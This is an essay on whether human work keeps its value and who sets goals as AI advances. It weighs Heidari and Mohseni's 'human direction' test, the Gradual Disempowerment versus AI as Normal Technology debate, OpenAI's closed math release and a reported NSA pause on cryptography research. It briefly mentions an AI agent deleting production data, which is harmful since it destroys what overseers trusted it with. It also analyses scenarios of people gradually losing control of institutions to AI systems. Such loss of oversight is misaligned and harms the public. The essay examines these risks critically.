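People still play chess and Go, although a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. The philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A chess player could look up the best move on a phone, but would then no longer be playing chess. On this view, part of the worth of an activity lies in doing it, and a better machine does not reduce that part.

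The same can be true of making things. Keil spent eight months building a first drone, set it on fire and crashed it into a neighbour's roof, and admits that a superintelligent AI "surely could have done better". Receiving a finished drone would presumably have been less satisfying. Heidari and Mohseni make a related argument about science. They argue that people with an oracle that answered every question correctly but never explained why would still lack understanding, which they consider an achievement worth having for its own sake.

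Many people work partly because they want others to need what they make, or because they want to be the best at it. A better machine can remove both reasons, even if the work is as enjoyable as before. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and explained that even if he became the best human player, there would be an AI he could not beat.

Human work seems to keep its value most easily where people can keep machines out and nobody else needs the result. Chess tournament organisers ban computers and search players for them, and nobody outside the game needs a chess victory. On decomp.dev, Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects were mainly human work, and plenty of people want a video game's source code and do not care who wrote it.

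Those conditions make it hard to earn a living. Millions of people play chess, but very few could live on tournament prizes. Watchmaking is a more hopeful case. Quartz watches, which went on sale in 1969, keep better time than mechanical ones and cost far less. Employment in the Swiss watch industry fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to little more than 30,000 in the mid-1980s, although a strong currency also contributed. The industry later regained many of those jobs, largely by selling expensive mechanical watches to people who didn't need a watch to tell the time. These customers are paying for something they can see and show to others, whereas an airline has no such reason to pay extra for an engine bracket designed by a person.

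People can enjoy creative work without being paid for it, as choir singers do, but the highest levels of skill usually take years of full-time practice, which few people can afford without a salary. If companies stop paying beginners to design things, hobbyists may go on enjoying the work while the expertise disappears. Hao and colleagues found that research teams using AI averaged two junior scientists, compared with nearly three on other teams, though their data do not show whether AI was the cause.

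Heidari and Mohseni consider a similar objection about public money. The value of understanding may be a good reason for individuals to do science, but it is harder to justify paying for slower science if AI could find a cure years sooner. They concede that money spent on explaining a cure can't be spent on finding others, even if doctors can use the cure before anyone understands it. Part of their case for funding explanations is practical, because people who understand a treatment can notice and correct its failures. A phone case drawn by hand offers no such benefit, so the person who draws it will need either customers who want it because it was drawn by hand or another source of income.

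## Who sets the goals

Customers and funders make important choices before any designer starts work, because most people can only make what somebody will pay for. They control direction by deciding which projects exist, for example whether money and computing time go to lighter brackets, new antibiotics or better advertising. An engineer who checks or signs off a bracket can correct, reject or stop it, but has control over only that project.

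People can control each project without controlling which goals are pursued overall, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 1,000 companies each ask an AI system to suggest new products, and a careful engineer in each company studies every design and rejects the bad ones. Each project is under human control, but if most of the systems suggest phone accessories, the companies will make a great many of them even though nobody chose that overall result. A research funder is in the opposite position. It may never look inside a laboratory, but it decides what laboratories look for by paying for malaria research and turning down other proposals.

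### A named person who can refuse

The second half of Heidari and Mohseni's test for delegating research to AI is "human direction", which requires accountable people to keep deciding which questions matter and what findings mean. Public institutions and the communities that research affects have authority over its goals, priorities and uses, and researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. These areas of authority sometimes overlap. For example, the amount of evidence a drug trial needs depends partly on how bad it would be to approve a useless drug, so scientists and patients may have to decide the amount together.

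Heidari and Mohseni would let researchers use AI to propose as many questions as they like. But for each question a team pursues, they want a named researcher to answer for the choice, give reasons for it and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. They ask for this because nobody can observe the choice itself. If an AI system ranks 50 questions and a researcher takes the top one, an outsider can't tell whether the researcher thought about the choice. But the outsider can ask why the second question was worse, and a researcher who never considered that question will struggle to answer.

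Software can enforce part of this. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes BLAZE, a research system that starts from a question people write and stops at certain points for their approval. A project with unresolved objections goes back to an earlier stage. Yao and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this makes research more reliable, and users could come to approve these steps as readily as programmers approve an agent's commands. The approvals also give people control over only that project.

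Whoever judges finished work also helps set the direction of research, because researchers aim for what reviewers reward. Narayanan (2026) warned machine-learning researchers in the talk *What will be left for us to work on?* that automating peer review essentially gives AI systems control over the direction of a field's progress.

Inside companies, the power to refuse is spread among the staff. Göpfert and colleagues argue that a company will be less sensitive to unethical behaviour if it replaces engineers, who can criticise or expose such behaviour, with computer systems. A company that needs 50 engineers to build a product that spies on its users has to find 50 who are willing, and any of them could talk to a newspaper. If it needs only two engineers and an AI agent, it has far fewer people to persuade.

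### If an AI system knew what people want

Scientists and funders currently choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. An AI system that understood human values perfectly and took everyone's preferences into account might well choose better. Heidari and Mohseni accept this premise and welcome AI that proposes research agendas in this way, but they still want people to decide.

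They reply that values are not fixed facts to be discovered. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they hold that the people affected settle what is significant by deliberating about it. They compare this to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

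The analogy supports them in a way they don't mention. People read, argue and change their minds before an election partly because they are going to vote. If a government replaced elections with predictions, citizens would have less reason to form opinions, and the system would gradually have less to predict. The premise that a system knows people's values is also hard to confirm. Someone has to compare its choices with the ones people make after careful thought, so people would have to keep making some of these choices themselves.

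For many decisions in the production chain, however, the analogy is weak. An election decides who may make laws for everyone, including those who voted for somebody else. Nobody voted on whether GE should redesign an engine bracket, and little authority would have been lost if a program had picked the part. Heidari and Mohseni accept a version of this point. They would reserve full deliberation for important decisions, such as research priorities, and let people delegate many routine ones as long as people still set the standards and can reject the results.

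The analogy also doesn't show how much deliberation is worth. If the AI system's choice of research would save 10,000 lives and a committee's choice would save 8,000, 2,000 more people would die if the committee decided. Heidari and Mohseni admit that human judgment can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests, and they want people who override an AI proposal to do so openly. That would at least let the public see the loss and object to it.

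### A cure that comes later

The same problem arises if AI working alone could find a cure years sooner than a team led by people. Heidari and Mohseni accept that doctors may use a tested treatment that nobody can explain, so the objection applies mainly to the time people spend on the research.

That time may be a small part of the total. Narayanan points out that clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years, are often the hard part of developing a treatment. Suppose AI alone finds a drug in a month, a human-led team finds it in two years, and the trials take 12 years either way. Human leadership then lengthens the whole process by about a sixth. But if the disease kills 100,000 people a year and the drug would have saved them all, the delay leads to nearly 200,000 more deaths. The objection is serious even when trials take most of the time.

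For such cases Heidari and Mohseni propose an "urgent-need track", on which researchers may hand the experiments and their interpretation entirely to AI and leave the work of understanding for later. They set four conditions:

- The stakes are exceptional.
- The people with authority over research goals, or their legitimate representatives, decide on the suspension democratically.
- Researchers disclose it.
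- The results get priority when people later work on explaining them.

Human direction stays in force throughout, so people still decide which questions to pursue and what the results mean for them.

The democratic condition would be hard to meet in an emergency. If a new disease kills 1,000 people a day, 30,000 die while a parliament debates for a month. A country would need to agree in advance on who may declare an emergency and for what kinds of research. None of the four conditions includes an end date. A time limit would be a useful addition because governments have often kept emergency powers longer than they needed them.

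It is also unclear how much control people would keep over the direction of the work. An official who has to decide what a result about a drug means for patients would have only the AI system's interpretation to rely on. The official could still refuse to use the drug, but would have trouble giving a reason.

### Losing influence without a coup

Even if every research team followed these rules, people could lose control over the direction of research because of how companies and governments compete. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about the economy, culture and the state.

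The argument begins with two reasons why institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because institutions need human work and thought. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and has money to spend because somebody needs the customer's work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. States need people as taxpayers, administrators and soldiers, so even autocrats have had reasons to educate them and keep some of their support.

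The next premise is that competition rewards replacing people. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose to a rival that lets AI systems make faster and better decisions. The rival can copy its AI systems, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Companies and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the replacement.

Once institutions need people less, people have less influence over them. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. If an institution already rewards something harmful, AI systems may also pursue that reward more effectively than people did.

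Finally, a loss in one area makes losses elsewhere harder to resist. Voters could try to protect their jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits to influence politicians and public opinion.

This can happen through a series of reasonable business decisions, without anyone seizing power or any AI system plotting against people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich through investments or government payments but decide less and less, and a worse one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford basic goods. They think the worse outcome could lead to human extinction. Making each AI system follow its developers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either outcome, because the developers face the same competition.

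In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. It shows a society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against changes they disliked. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. He expects the mere prospect of powerful AI to cause major social conflict, which could slow, redirect or reverse its adoption.

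Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that people may see what is happening and still fail to coordinate, because anyone who holds back alone falls behind. This is less of a problem where one rule binds all the competitors. North Carolina requires a licensed engineer's seal on the design of any substantial building, so no firm loses a contract there to a rival that skips the engineer. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more convincing for products such as chips and software, which companies can design in whichever country has the loosest rules.

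### The crane operator's job

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain much more necessary. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

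They expect change to take decades because organisations adapt slowly. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan describes how factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else, which did not work well. It took about 40 years to develop factories laid out around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers. He thinks companies have barely begun the equivalent reorganisation for AI.

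Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes answering for it and maintaining it. AI mostly speeds up the middle part, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. He compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the lifting. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, he predicts that most human tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control.

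If this is right, an early step in the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* fails, because institutions will go on needing people. Removing oversight may not bring a competitive advantage either. Narayanan says that many companies that rushed to automate ran into unexpected costs and legal liabilities, for example when an agent deleted production data. His team found that AI agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and failing safely, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

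The two sides want to avoid the same outcome. Narayanan says a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were perfectly aligned. He thinks people can prevent it through policy and politics and objects to giving up before trying.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison with the industrial revolution. People moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, but it is not obvious what work they would move to if machines replaced brain power too. Narayanan answers that people will judge what is worth building, because AI does best at tasks whose results a computer can check. He said in July 2026 that language models seemed nowhere near the great leaps of human scientific creativity. Four months later, on 20 November, Alpöge released the proof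 of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Computers can check proofs, so Narayanan's general rule may still hold, but predictions about what AI can't do have become a poor basis for planning a career.

*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, makes the simpler objection that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is correct, and Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual process. Narayanan himself accepts that AI systems that improve their own successors could break the pattern, but he doubts that this alone would put everyone out of work.

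The crane comparison has another limit, which is that the operator controls the crane but someone else decided what to build and where. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the number of jobs even if most people in those jobs have no say in setting the goals.

### Telling the two forecasts apart

Neither side has published a list of tests that would settle the disagreement, so some predictions in this table are inferences from their arguments.

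| What to measure | If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right | If *AI as Normal Technology* is right |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of US output, now about 60% | Falls towards zero | Stays substantial for decades |
| Consumer spending, now about 70% of US output | Falls, unless other income replaces wages | Changes little |
| Work in jobs that use AI | AI takes over deciding and evaluating too | People do more deciding and evaluating |
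| Companies with strict human oversight | Lose to competitors without it | Keep up, because failures of automation are expensive |
| Government revenue | Comes increasingly from AI profits | Still comes largely from people's work |

Employment figures from the next few years may not help much in choosing between the two forecasts, because healthy wages today fit both. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown and the number of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI has been good at translation for years. But Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do every task.

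Labour's share of output could also fall too late to serve as a warning. A company might keep all its engineers on full pay for years after they have stopped following what its agents do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a measure that might show this sooner, the "oversight gap" between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight people achieve. Oversight here includes both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by giving people better tools for checking.

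### Hundreds of theorems on one day

Even if people stay in control of AI, a small group may make the decisions for everyone else. Göpfert and colleagues warn that a monopoly over technological progress would differ in kind from a monopoly over one product, such as smartphones. A company that controlled the best design system could influence what every other company was able to invent.

Mathematicians faced a version of this problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of results on open problems, all produced by a model that outsiders couldn't use. The release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI considered 63 percent of the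 372 problems fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27 percent. The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that mathematicians were divided between excitement and alarm. They worried about peer review, the culture of research and whether graduate study would keep its value.

OpenAI had taken some care over the release. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, set up procedures for revising and citing the papers, and stated how many problems it had tried. OpenAI also promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean.

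Much of the dispute concerned what OpenAI withheld. It published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Many university departments could afford to ask such a model their own questions, but they had no access to it. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly.

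The release partly met Heidari and Mohseni's standard. They approve of companies that publish results openly with machine-checkable proofs and pay for work on understanding them. They disapprove of releasing results faster than mathematicians can examine them, or in forms that others can't independently reproduce. Within four days, three of the proofs were withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs, though Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

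People directed this work from start to finish. Mathematicians had posed the problems, and OpenAI's staff chose which ones to try and when to publish. But a doctoral student who had spent three years on one of the 372 problems had no part in that choice. The announcement names only OpenAI as its author, so the student had no particular person to ask for reasons. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that the scientific community's norms do not bind AI companies in the way they bind universities. The advisory group could recommend better practices but could not make OpenAI follow them.

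### Research that a government wanted to slow

Governments can put more pressure on AI companies than mathematicians can, as shown by a dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use.

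Publishing such findings lets organisations drop a weak new encryption method before they depend on it. They are now replacing older encryption with methods meant to withstand quantum computers, and the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that AI could hardly have become good at this work at a better time.

The US government was apparently more worried about what the companies had not published. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) summarised a *New York Times* report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. According to the report, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American communications, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

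*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government months earlier that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption in general use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei did not know whether all the companies had paused. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed the accounts of a pause.

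If the accounts are accurate, they count somewhat against *Gradual Disempowerment*, because a government slowed research that competing companies wanted to do. This is the kind of resistance Jedlička says the scenario leaves out. But states have always wanted to protect their secrets, and they might not act as firmly to preserve their citizens' influence over the economy.

The episode also shows that human direction is hard to combine with secrecy. A published method for breaking encryption could let criminals into bank accounts before the banks had changed their systems, so there was a good reason for secrecy. An elected administration also has more right to set limits for the public than OpenAI has to set priorities for mathematicians. But voters can't judge a request they don't know about. Nobody had publicly taken responsibility for this request, and the people whose messages were at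 risk had no way to object.

Heidari and Mohseni suggest that publicly governed or open AI models for science would make control over research more accountable. An open model would have helped mathematicians in October, but it might also have helped people break ciphers. A publicly governed model need not be open to everyone. A public institute could run it and let researchers apply to use it, as astronomers apply for time on a large telescope. A committee at the institute would turn down some requests, including some from cryptographers, and its members could sign their names to the reasons for each refusal.
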